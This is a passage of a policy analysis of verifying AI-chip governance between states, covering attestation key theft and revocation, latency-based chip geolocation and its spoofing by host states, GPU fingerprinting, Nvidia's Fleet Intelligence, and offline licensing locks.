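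A host with influence over the vendor could subvert attestation without exploiting a flaw. Nvidia is an American company, so if the United States were the host, a foreign verifier might fear that Washington had asked Nvidia to sign an update that under-reports what the chips do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* outlines a system in which several parties must approve each update before a chip accepts it, which would help with new hardware. With a single signing key, however, the foreign state would have to establish that the vendor never approved a secret update. A signature proves only that the vendor approved a particular update, so this would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the key.

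### What "up to date" means, and what revocation can repair

Checking a CPU's report includes finding out whether the processor has the latest security fixes. Intel labels a processor that passes "UpToDate", and the servers in the TEE.fail experiments had this label. The underlying weakness is in the hardware that encrypts memory. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated it cannot fix this by updating the processor's microcode, its lowest level of changeable instructions. They expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

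Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that an earlier Intel design for consumer machines resisted these attacks, but that Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. He considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for a robust hardware fix.

The label therefore separates patched processors from unpatched ones, but does not show whether anyone has opened the server. A report forged with a key from an updated machine will also appear up to date. A verifier has good reason to reject reports from outdated machines, but much less reason to be reassured when all the reports are current, especially if the host has had sole access to the servers for a year.

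Revocation is the usual remedy for a stolen key. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes a service that gives the current status of each device identity certificate. Once Nvidia revokes a certificate, verifiers that consult the service will reject every later report that depends on it. But Nvidia first has to know which key has leaked. Copying a key leaves the original in place, and a signature made with the copy is just as valid. A verifier might catch a host by noticing that one processor appears to be in two places, but a host could avoid this by using each stolen key only for the server it came from.

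If a flaw affects a whole product line, the vendor can revoke every key in it. Verifiers will then reject forged reports, but they will also reject honest ones, so they will have no usable attestation from those chips even though the chips keep working.

Stolen keys are also hard to replace. An Nvidia chip's device identity key is permanent, so revoking it leaves the chip without a usable identity. The attestation keys on server CPUs change with security updates, as Sakurai notes, but if the weakness is in the hardware, the host can extract the new key too. Revocation also doesn't show when a key was stolen, so a verifier that learns in December that a host has been stealing keys has to reconsider the reports it accepted in June.

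### Vouching for the building

Because these reports are weak, engineers have proposed adding evidence about who has custody of the machine. Proof of Cloud, a design by Rezabek and colleagues, combines the CPU's report with one from a trusted platform module, a security component in the server for which the cloud provider issues a certificate. A cryptographic link shows that both reports came from the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues built the design on Google Cloud servers with Intel CPUs. They argue that the provider can be trusted because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by physically attacking its own machines.

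TEE Anchor, which Sakurai published in September 2026, is simpler. An organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each CPU it manages, and the verifier checks that this identifier matches the one in the CPU's report. The check adds about five milliseconds. Even with a stolen attestation key, an attacker could not pass off a server at home as one of the organisation's machines, because the CPU maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. If the organisation sells a machine or discovers an attack, it can revoke its own certificate without waiting for the CPU maker, which may be slow to act. The prototype covers CPUs but not accelerators, so a verifier would still need a reliable link between the CPU and the accelerator.

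Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines. A host state has that access if the operator is a state company, a ministry or a private firm that must obey government orders. The operator's technicians could take keys from servers on the approved list and forge reports that would pass because the identifiers would match. The economic argument also fails, since a national laboratory has no customers to lose and a firm under a secret order has little choice. In these cases, the operator's certificate provides no assurance beyond the host's own word.

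These schemes would be more useful if the operator answered to someone other than the host state. If a Gulf government seized an American cloud company's local data centre, the company could revoke the certificates at once, and the verifier would know not to trust any later reports from those machines. But the company might not notice if the government instead recruited two of its night-shift technicians. A foreign operator therefore gives decent protection against an open breach, but less against a covert one.

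Another option is to take the decision away from the operator. Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations keep a shared registry of processors and their physical locations. Registration can involve members witnessing a machine in person or attaching tamper-evident radio tags, and a majority must approve each addition. Sakurai counts the expense against the scheme, but two states that distrust each other most need someone other than the host to have seen the machine, and the expense pays for that.

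A treaty inspectorate could keep a similar registry of accelerators and the servers that contain them. Inspectors would have to return regularly, because the host could open a server between visits. Enclosures that react to tampering might allow longer gaps between inspections. If the host expelled the inspectors, the registry would still be a good record of where the chips had been, but it would become weaker evidence of what they were doing with each passing month.

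### Algorithms fixed in silicon

All of these schemes rely on the assumption that nobody can forge a signature without the secret key. A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December 2026 gave reason to examine that assumption (Anthropic, 2026). Each company had been testing models it had not yet released when its researchers discovered mathematical weaknesses in cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses are as old as the methods themselves. The companies named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said that there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the findings do not affect the US standards agency NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics.

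The public therefore cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect the signatures on AI chips. Nvidia uses elliptic-curve signatures, a widespread older type, in at least part of its certificate system. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows one on a certificate for the reference values of Nvidia network cards. The companies' reassurance does not cover these signatures because they are not among the post-quantum standards, but that is not evidence that anyone has broken them.

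Chips are harder to move to post-quantum cryptography than most systems because a software update cannot change everything in them. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the end of June 2027, but an accelerator has its device key in fuses and its first signature check in code that nobody can rewrite. The H100 went on sale in 2022, two years before NIST published its main post-quantum standards, so its fixed parts probably depend on older algorithms.

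Updated firmware might give such a chip a new, post-quantum attestation key, which inspectors could record in person so that later reports would not depend on the old certificates. But the chip would still use the old signature algorithm to check its firmware at every start. Anyone who could forge Nvidia's signature under that algorithm could get altered firmware past the check on every chip of the same design, without stealing a secret from each one. Only new silicon would fully fix this, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

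## Locating a chip by the delay of its answers

Attestation doesn't reveal where a chip is, but timing its answers can help narrow down its location. Engineers had already proposed timing cloud providers' servers because customers worried that providers might breach their contracts by moving data to a cheaper country. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adapted the method to AI accelerators.

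Satellite navigation would locate a chip more precisely than response delay does, but it would be much easier to fool. GPS signals hardly reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked them for about $200. Internet addresses are just as easy to disguise.

### From a round trip to a radius

A landmark server measures how long the chip takes to sign and return a fresh random number. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200,000 kilometres per second. Half the round trip is the time one way, so the chip can be no farther from the server than

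*r* = ½ × *t* × ⅔*c*,

where *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light in a vacuum. Every millisecond of round trip adds 100 kilometres to the radius. An answer after 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 kilometres of the server, and an answer after 20 milliseconds puts it within 2,000. With several landmarks, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

IAPS works through an example that uses one-way signal times from a landmark in Osaka. A Japanese company buys a controlled chip and installs it in Tokyo. The signal takes 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 kilometres of the landmark and makes it implausible that the chip is in China. If the company instead resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal takes 24.24 milliseconds and the radius grows to 4,848 kilometres, which includes both Shanghai and Tokyo. The slower response is therefore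 a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the chip was smuggled.

### Why a slow answer proves so little

Suppose the chip is at distance *d* and signals travel at speed *v*. The round trip takes 2*d*/*v* plus some extra time *w*, which includes congestion, detours, the time the chip needs to sign, and any delay the host adds on purpose. The verifier's radius is then

*r* = *d* + ½*vw*.

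The host can make *w* arbitrarily large but cannot make it negative, so the radius is never smaller than the true distance. Therefore, only a fast answer narrows down where the chip is.

Ordinary internet traffic already produces very large values of *w*. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than the 349 milliseconds between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. By the formula, 356 milliseconds gives a radius of 35,600 kilometres. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

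Deliberate delay helps a host more when the verifier estimates the chip's likeliest position from typical internet speeds. In experiments from 2010 that IAPS cites, added delay moved a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. When the verifier uses the strict limit instead, delay only widens the circle in which the chip could be. IAPS therefore suggests setting a time limit for answers. If a chip exceeds it, the verifier cannot rule out that the chip is in a restricted country, whatever the reason for the delay. The host is then responsible for arranging a connection good enough to pass.

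The host could also lease dark fibre, which is spare cable with no other traffic on it, to answer faster than the verifier expects. IAPS estimates that one strand from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdańsk in Poland, about 100 kilometres away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Dark fibre removes congestion but does not carry light any faster, so a verifier can allow for it by assuming the host has a perfect cable. A landmark in Gdańsk would then have to reject any answer that took a millisecond or more. An honest data centre in Warsaw would fail that test and need a landmark of its own.

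Radio and laser links are a harder problem, because signals in air or space travel about one and a half times as fast as in fibre. With a perfect radio link, a chip 118 kilometres away could appear to be within 79 kilometres. The verifier can prevent this by using the vacuum speed in the formula, which increases every radius by half. But IAPS found in trial calculations that chips whose reported locations were true would then often fail the check, perhaps more than half the time. Switching between fibre and radio takes time, which may cancel the host's advantage. The fibre speed is probably good enough for most export-control purposes, but a treaty verifier facing a state that can build its own radio links should use the vacuum speed and place more landmarks.

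### Where the landmarks have to stand

Export control is the easier case because the United States mostly wants to know that a chip is outside China or Russia, and most permitted data centres are far from both. IAPS estimated that several dozen landmarks at most would cover the world, and that the scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald estimated up to $1 million for firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the chip makers' profits.

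Verifying a treaty between rivals would require a more precise location. If the host is China, the verifier already expects the chips to be in China and wants to know whether they are in the declared data centre. If the nearest foreign landmark is 1,500 kilometres from that data centre, its measurements can only place the chips within a circle of at least that radius, which will contain many cities. The landmark therefore has to be near the data centre, on the host's own soil, like the seismic stations that arms controllers wanted inside the Soviet Union.

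The host can then reach the landmark as well as the chip. A landmark server under the host's control could report a shorter delay than it measured, making a distant chip look close without a faster cable. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. The verifier could guard its landmarks with its own staff, but only while the host let them stay.

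Even trustworthy landmarks close to the chip would leave some uncertainty about its location. According to IAPS, the best recent methods have a median error below 10 kilometres when landmarks are plentiful. That is accurate enough to tell one city from another, but not to tell a declared data hall from an undeclared one on the same industrial estate.

### Tests on rented accelerators

The method works on real machines when nobody interferes. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented five accelerators as ordinary customers, without using Nvidia's keys. To locate one of them, a B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measuring devices at registered positions around the world. Of the 169 devices that got a reply, one reported a round trip of less than a millisecond from a distant location, which is physically impossible. They attributed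 this to an error in the device's registered position and discarded the result.

The other 168 placed the B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. The nearest device gave the tightest single limit, a radius of 79 kilometres based on a delay of 0.79 milliseconds. The measurements also ruled out all eleven decoy sites, other places where the provider might have put the machine.

Results were worse with fewer landmarks nearby. Alpay and Alpay placed an older V100 within 270 kilometres of its declared site, again ruling out every decoy. In a cruder test, they timed messages from a machine in Sofia to 30 landmarks, and the tightest radius was 3,168 kilometres. That radius excluded New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik.

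The providers in these tests had no reason to cheat. The B200's timed replies came from an open network port on the server, and the accelerator was measured separately. A host that wanted to deceive the verifier could therefore move the accelerator and leave the server where it was. Alpay and Alpay concede that a host with physical control can also cut the power, refuse to run the test or avoid services that outsiders can reach. The precision measured with these willing hosts is an upper limit on what a verifier can expect from an unwilling one.

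### A stand-in near the landmark

The location check depends on the chip's key staying secret. A host that has copied the key can send the chip abroad and have an ordinary computer near the landmark sign in its place. Without the key, that computer would have to forward each challenge to the real chip, and the extra distance would add a measurable delay.

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying the chip by the tiny physical differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. The host can't copy these differences out of the chip. In their method, many parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint.

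If a chip had only one fixed fingerprint, the host could record it, move the chip and replay the recording. Tee and Happel therefore start each race with a random number, called a seed, so that different seeds produce different fingerprints. The seed sets which racers take part and how long each one waits. The verifier records a chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the chip goes on sale, and afterwards uses each seed only once.

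The method, which uses no stored key, was tested on 24 rented H200s, with two seeds and ten runs per seed on each chip, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the register and two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Taking the better match of two checks raised this to 100 percent.

These results are good for a small experiment, but a national fleet would be much more demanding. The 95 percent confidence interval for the paired checks extends down to 98.5 percent. If 1.5 percent of checks went wrong, checking 100,000 chips daily would produce 1,500 false alarms a day. Registration would also take the manufacturer almost twelve hours of measurement per chip, because a daily check for five years needs 1,825 seeds, each requiring eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

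Tee and Happel also leave open whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Alpay and Alpay have some encouraging evidence from a different kind of fingerprint, a map of how long each part of a chip takes to reach its memory. On a consumer card running at full load, the map barely changed in six hours. However, the two chips they distinguished with complete accuracy were different models, which are easier to tell apart than two H200s. Their map is also fixed, so a host could record it.

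### Fingerprints are too slow to time

A fingerprint can defeat a stand-in only if it is part of the timed answer. The verifier then measures the signal's travel time and the chip's computing time together, and has to subtract the computing time to get a distance. Tee and Happel's fingerprint takes about 2.9 seconds. If that varies by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 29 milliseconds, or about 2,900 kilometres, so a chip registered in Singapore could be in southern China without the verifier detecting it.

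To locate a chip to within 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to know the computing time to within one millisecond, or about one part in 2,900. The host could also cheat by speeding up the computation, either by overclocking the chip or by running it more efficiently. A 1 percent improvement would let the host hide 29 milliseconds of extra signal travel time. Tee and Happel identify both problems. Their experiment tested only whether they could recognise a chip, not whether they could locate one.

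Separating the two measurements doesn't help. Suppose the verifier first times a quick signature and then asks for a slow fingerprint without timing it closely. A stand-in with a stolen key can give the signature at once, pass the seed to the real chip abroad and return the genuine fingerprint a few seconds later. Both checks pass, although the chip is in the wrong country.

Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed the standard cryptographic defence against slow answers in 1993. In their distance-bounding protocols, the timed part consists of fast exchanges of single bits, and the prover does the slow signing afterwards. But the prover's identity still depends on a secret key, so the defence fails against a host that has copied it. A fingerprint would itself have to be fast. It would have to finish in a tenth of a second, 29 times faster than the present one, for a 1 percent variation in its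 running time to hide no more than 100 kilometres.

Until someone achieves that, fingerprints look more useful for inspections than for remote checks. An inspector standing beside a server doesn't need to measure distance, and could use her own software to check in a few seconds whether the chip is the one the manufacturer registered. That would expose a dummy or a substitute even if the host had stolen every chip's cryptographic key.

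### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's deployed system, Fleet Intelligence, depends on keys. It monitors accelerators in customers' data centres, mainly to help operators find overheating, faults and idle machines. When it first described the service, Nvidia called it "opt-in" and "customer-installed", and said that its chips contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The customer installs a small open-source program, or agent, on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent can read the machine's condition but cannot change its configuration. It sends Nvidia data on power, temperature, use and errors. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, it also collects signed measurements from the accelerator and forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On Hopper chips such as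 the H100, Fleet Intelligence provides only monitoring, so the operator's own server is the only source for the chip's identity.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 accelerators and uses communication delays, along with data from the servers, to assess whether they are at authorised sites. This resists a dishonest operator better if Nvidia's server measures the delays, because the operator can then only lengthen them. If the agent measures them, an operator who alters the agent can report any delay.

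From 30 November 2026, Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which was previously optional (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The requirement is meant to prove where the chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*), and the US Bureau of Industry and Security will be able to audit the results (IANS, 2026, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*).

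The requirement gives the neoclouds a strong commercial reason to keep the agent running, because they need Nvidia's future chips, but it doesn't prevent them from removing it. If a government ordered every operator on its territory to uninstall the agent, they could do so the same day and the chips would keep working. Nvidia would know at once that the reports had stopped, and could refuse further sales. This threat would worry a company that buys new chips every year more than a ministry that already had the ones it wanted. As announced, the requirement covers neoclouds, so a government laboratory would not have to install the agent.

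Location is also a poor guide to who is using a chip. A company in Shanghai can rent an accelerator in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will still pass every location check. Martin reports that Nvidia is separately implementing new US rules on remote access.

### Timing compared with inspection

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study he and two colleagues did at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. She cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The CSET team asked which ways of locating chips would help catch the smugglers.

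One comparison covered five kinds of method for locating chips: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes GPS, network addresses and timed pings. Only physical inspections and timed pings met all four criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The others were not secure enough, and some had other weaknesses as well.

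The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two qualifying methods. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still said that pings have "serious limitations" and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He recommended physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

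Avellar and Grunewald also favour pings as the first check, with inspections when something looks wrong. They suggest that the US government pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to the nearest embassy or consulate. They rate this as highly effective, while CSET considers mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. The disagreement matters because a mailed chip is one of the few forms of evidence that doesn't depend on a network connection. Embassy staff would still need a signed answer from each chip to rule out replicas.

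CSET's cost comparison concerns smuggling, where the cheat is usually a company and the local government may be indifferent or even helpful. A host state that has turned against the verifier can both block pings and refuse visas to inspectors. Neither method can then find diverted chips, so comparing how many each finds per dollar is of little use. Earlier results still have some value because they show where the chips were just before the state stopped cooperating.

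### When one chip goes silent, and when all of them do

A single missing answer means very little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 accelerators at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year. At that rate, a country with 100,000 chips would retire more than one a day through ordinary faults. Others would be switched off for maintenance or in transit to a new owner. But the verifier can ask for the missing chip. An honest owner can send it to the embassy even if it is broken, so failing to produce it is more suspicious than a missing answer.

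A cluster of missing answers is stronger evidence. A group of 500 chips should lose about two a year to faults. If all 500 stop answering in one week while other machines in the same building continue, unrelated breakdowns are not a credible explanation. The chips may have lost power, or the owner may have sold them. If they all came through the same reseller, an investigator can start there.

When all the chips in a country stop answering, the verifier can check whether other servers there have stopped too. A damaged cable or a national power failure would also cut off banks, universities and websites. If these still answer from the same cities, someone has probably blocked the check-ins deliberately. The verifier would reach this conclusion within hours, and with much more confidence than it could have about any single chip.

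A host state can hide diverted chips better by silencing its whole fleet than by silencing only those chips. If 500 chips in a fleet of 100,000 stop responding, the verifier knows which 500 to look for. If all 100,000 stop, it cannot tell the diverted chips from the rest, most of which may be running the same work in the same racks as the day before. But silencing the whole fleet also does the host more harm, because every cloud company in the country loses the ability to show that it is complying and may lose its supply of new chips as a result.

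The verifier's last good measurements also go out of date quickly. A chip that answered on Monday from within 79 kilometres of a landmark could be on another continent by Wednesday. Large installations are harder to move, and a satellite may show that a big data centre is still drawing power. However, 500 H100s need only about half a megawatt, too little to detect reliably from space, so satellites could miss them leaving a large site or arriving at a small one.

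If an agreement treats silence as a breach, the host has to prove that its chips are where it says they are. Location checks suit this arrangement because, according to IAPS, they let owners make verifiable claims about their chips and do not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring".

If the host later restores the connection, the verifier can locate the chips again within minutes, as long as their keys are still secret. It can also identify any missing chips by checking the answers against the old register. But the new answers will not show where the other chips were while the connection was down. In three months without a connection, a host could bring thousands of chips together for a forbidden training run, return them to their declared sites, and then pass every location check on the first day the connection is restored.

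## Offline licensing: chips that slow down or stop unless renewed

Under the schemes described so far, a host that cuts its connection for three months keeps all of its computing power. Offline licensing would let it keep that power only until its chips' licences ran out. Each licence would cover a limited time or amount of computation.

Offline licensing is still a proposal. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed it in January 2024. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, also proposed it and wanted a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip.

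### How a licence works

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, divide offline licensing into a licence, a meter and a throttle. The licence sets how much work the chip may do. The meter could measure that work in arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or time. The throttle cuts the chip's performance when the count reaches the limit.

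*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* describes a version that would need only new firmware. A regulator signs a small licence file that names one chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature and the name, and accepts the licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one used. The chip then counts down the allowed cycles and, at zero, stops computing until the owner supplies another licence. The paper's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which an H100 running at about 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

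The chip doesn't need a network connection to renew its licence. The owner of an isolated data centre can collect the chips' identity numbers, apply by email and carry the new licences in on a storage device. The host therefore can't keep the chips running by blocking the network, because the verifier stops them by withholding new licences.

In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, an expired chip keeps 1 percent of its performance. RAND compared this with Intel On Demand, under which customers paid to unlock dormant features in Intel's server processors. The comparison shows that a manufacturer can sell chips that check for a licence. It doesn't show that the check would withstand a state, because On Demand customers had little reason to attack it. Those who didn't pay lost only optional features and still had a working processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay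 as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that Intel archived the supporting software in November 2025 and seems to have abandoned the programme. Critics had objected to paying extra for circuits already in the processors they had bought.

### Enforcement without evidence

While the host cooperates, renewals give the verifier a rough measure of activity. If a licence would last a week at full speed and the owner asks for the next one after two weeks, the chip has probably been idle about half the time. The request doesn't show which model the chip was training. Once the requests stop, the verifier knows only the maximum computation the chip can still do, and can't tell whether the chip is idle, broken or still using its last licence.

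That limit also applies to chips that never report, which attestation cannot cover. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a government that makes some of its chips "go missing" in a way it can plausibly deny. Refusing licences for those chips leaves a host that really lost them no worse off, but soon makes them useless to a host that hid them. Baker and colleagues make the same point about undeclared data centres. They add that the verifier must first find chip factories and perhaps older computing clusters, because a licence scheme cannot restrict chips without the lock.

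### What a host could still compute

The work left to a host after a break depends on the number of chips, the days of licence remaining and the speed of each chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. With *N* chips and *d* days left, the host can do

*N* × *d* × 86,400 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵

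operations, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The table gives the results for 20,000 H100s.

| Days of licence left | Chip-days | Operations possible | Share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 7 × 10²³ | 0.7% |
| 7 | 140,000 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5% |
| 30 | 600,000 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 21% |
| 90 | 1,800,000 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 62% |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A host with 90 days of licence left could therefore perhaps train a leading model from scratch after expelling the verifier. With seven days left, it could do about a thirteenth as much computation. But 10²⁶ is only an upper limit, so some of those models may have needed much less, and better algorithms keep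 reducing the amount required.

The host could also start a forbidden run while its licences were still being renewed and stop cooperating when the run was nearly finished. If the run needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations and was nine-tenths complete, the last week of licence would be enough to finish it. Licensing limits what a host can start after it stops cooperating, so the verifier still needs another way to detect forbidden work before then.

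Larger fleets require shorter licences. To keep 100,000 H100s below 10²⁵ operations after renewals stop, the verifier could never let them hold licences with more than about three days left.

At the 1 percent fallback speed, 20,000 expired H100s would match 200 running at full speed and need about 40 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. A million would match 10,000 and take less than ten months. The fallback would therefore hardly help a small host, but a verifier would need a very large host's chips to stop completely.

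All these figures hold only if the host has no hidden store of licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* acknowledges that owners could save licences in case the regulator stops issuing them, and suggests requiring signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before it gets more. The limit on the stockpile would then depend on attestation, which a host with stolen keys may be able to forge. Fixed expiry dates would prevent owners from saving licences indefinitely, but the chip would need a clock that the host couldn't set back.

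### Thousands of small locks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of security blocks into the chip's circuits, each with its own usage allowance and licence check. Each block also performs a simple but necessary task, such as adding numbers or routing data within the chip. If a block's allowance reaches zero, it stops doing that task and the chip's calculations go wrong.

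To renew its allowance, a block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licence issuer. The issuer signs a licence that is valid only for that number. The host cannot collect licences in advance, because it doesn't know which numbers the blocks will generate. The issuer also sees every request, so it can refuse to renew the allowance of a chip that already has enough.

The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so after a break, any server that lost power would also lose its remaining licence. Large training runs regularly have hardware faults, and a host that couldn't safely restart its machines would probably get less work out of them than the table suggests.

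Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that 40,000 will be enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage. But even at three times the size, the blocks would use only 1.5 percent of the chip's transistors. The design effort looks like a bigger obstacle than the space, and chip makers would have to take on that work in their most valuable products.

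Petrie's main design has a clear advantage over attestation because the chip contains no secret for the host to steal. The chip needs only the issuer's public key to check a licence, and the matching secret key stays outside the host's territory. Attacks like TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from servers, would not help a host forge a licence.

The host may also worry that the random numbers could be used to leak its data. Petrie estimates that a renewal sends out about 10 kilobytes per chip, and concedes that this could raise fears of leaks, especially in data centres with no outside connection. For 20,000 chips, that is 200 megabytes, too little to hold a large AI model but enough for passwords or research notes. As Simmons found with signatures, numbers that look random can carry hidden messages, so the host would want its own assurance that the numbers the blocks generate are really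 random.

### One chip at a time, or all of them at once

A host with physical control of the chips can try to disable the blocks, but Petrie argues that it would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the circuits beside them. If a laboratory could disable one block a minute, which is a generous assumption, it would need about three and a half days to disable just over half the blocks on a chip with 10,000. At that rate, a hundred laboratories would need almost two years to unlock 20,000 chips, and newer chips would have overtaken them by then.

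The lock doesn't have to hold forever, but the host can start defeating it before openly ending cooperation. It could secretly unlock chips while still requesting licences for them, then stop cooperating once it had enough. CNAS recommends first making chips tamper-evident, which works where inspectors can sometimes examine the hardware, then hardening later generations until inspections matter less. A sealed enclosure that reacts to opening could add protection. Petrie designed the blocks mainly to resist a secret, privately run project with a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a state openly attacking its own chips as the harder, more ambitious case.

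A flaw shared by every chip would help the host far more than any laboratory could. If a mistake in the design let blocks accept false licences, the host could unlock its whole fleet at once, and no firmware update could repair the circuits. The same would happen if someone broke the signature algorithm. Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, and the public doesn't yet know whether the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 affect them.

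Petrie therefore recommends putting several kinds of block on each chip, so that if an attacker defeated one kind, the others would still stop the chip. Some would use other signature algorithms, including ones that resist quantum computers. One kind would use no cryptography. It would share 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, and each licence would have to contain 50 of those bits, selected at random by the block. But the host could try to read the secret bits out of the chip. A backdoor inserted at the factory could also defeat several kinds together, so Petrie wants auditors to take apart a sample of finished chips.

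The firmware version is much easier to defeat on a large scale. One flaw in an approved release could unlock every chip that can still install it. Nvidia began using a firmware limit in 2021 to slow cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards, and by May 2022 mining software had restored full speed on most of them. A state would have a much stronger motive to break a licence lock than the miners had to break Nvidia's limit.

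Licensing could still help with hosts that decline security updates, because the verifier could renew licences only for chips with the latest firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a similar rule for a separate processor guarding each chip, which would block the chip unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, such as every three months. If the host stopped cooperating, the updates would stop too, and any flaw discovered later would remain unpatched on every chip the host held. The host could then use such a flaw to reactivate expired chips, possibly years after the verifier had stopped worrying about them.

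Introducing the lock also takes time. Chips already in foreign data centres would need new firmware, which their owners would have to install, perhaps as a condition of buying more chips. Embedded blocks would require a new generation of chips. During the transition, a host planning a break would hold on to its unlocked chips the longest.

### Outages and hostages

Licences have to last long enough for an honest host's chips to keep running through a damaged cable or a failure at the issuer. Petrie suggests making them valid for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Frequent renewal also helps, because a chip that renews a seven-day licence every day has at least six days left when an outage begins, while one that renews once a week may have less than a day.

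A dishonest host can use the same reserve after it stops cooperating. If a verifier allows 30 days for repairs, 20,000 H100s could do another 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Sending licences by courier reduces the reserve an honest host needs, because it shortens the outages the host has to plan for. A one-week licence seems workable for a large operator with staff and a satellite link. A university with a few dozen chips would find this harder, but it could have a longer licence because its chips can do so little.

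Short licences also give the issuer more power over the host. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this power as an advantage, a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could use if AI development became dangerous. But if a country's hospitals, banks and ministries relied on the chips, a foreign authority could shut the chips down within a week, leaving the country little time to settle a dispute and no time to find replacements.

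Such pressure already exists in the supply of AI models and cloud services. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. It warns that other countries may have to accept conditions for continued access, such as limits on technology cooperation with China. It says the United Arab Emirates accepted such terms in its partnership with the United States. With licensed chips, the issuer could make a new demand at every renewal, even after the country had paid for the hardware.

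Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling and expects many states to reject it. American lawmakers have also been wary, and their Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, excludes kill switches. States that feared a cut-off could buy slower chips without the lock or build their own. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's chip industry, and weekly licences would give that rival another reason to invest.

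An agreement could reduce the danger by listing the only grounds for refusing a licence and requiring the issuer to apply them to each chip separately. The verifier could then stop 600 missing chips while the other 9,400 kept running. The host would still be relying on the issuer to keep its promise. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that an authority could use licences to restrict particular users arbitrarily, which a general rule programmed into every chip would not allow.

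### Who holds the signing key

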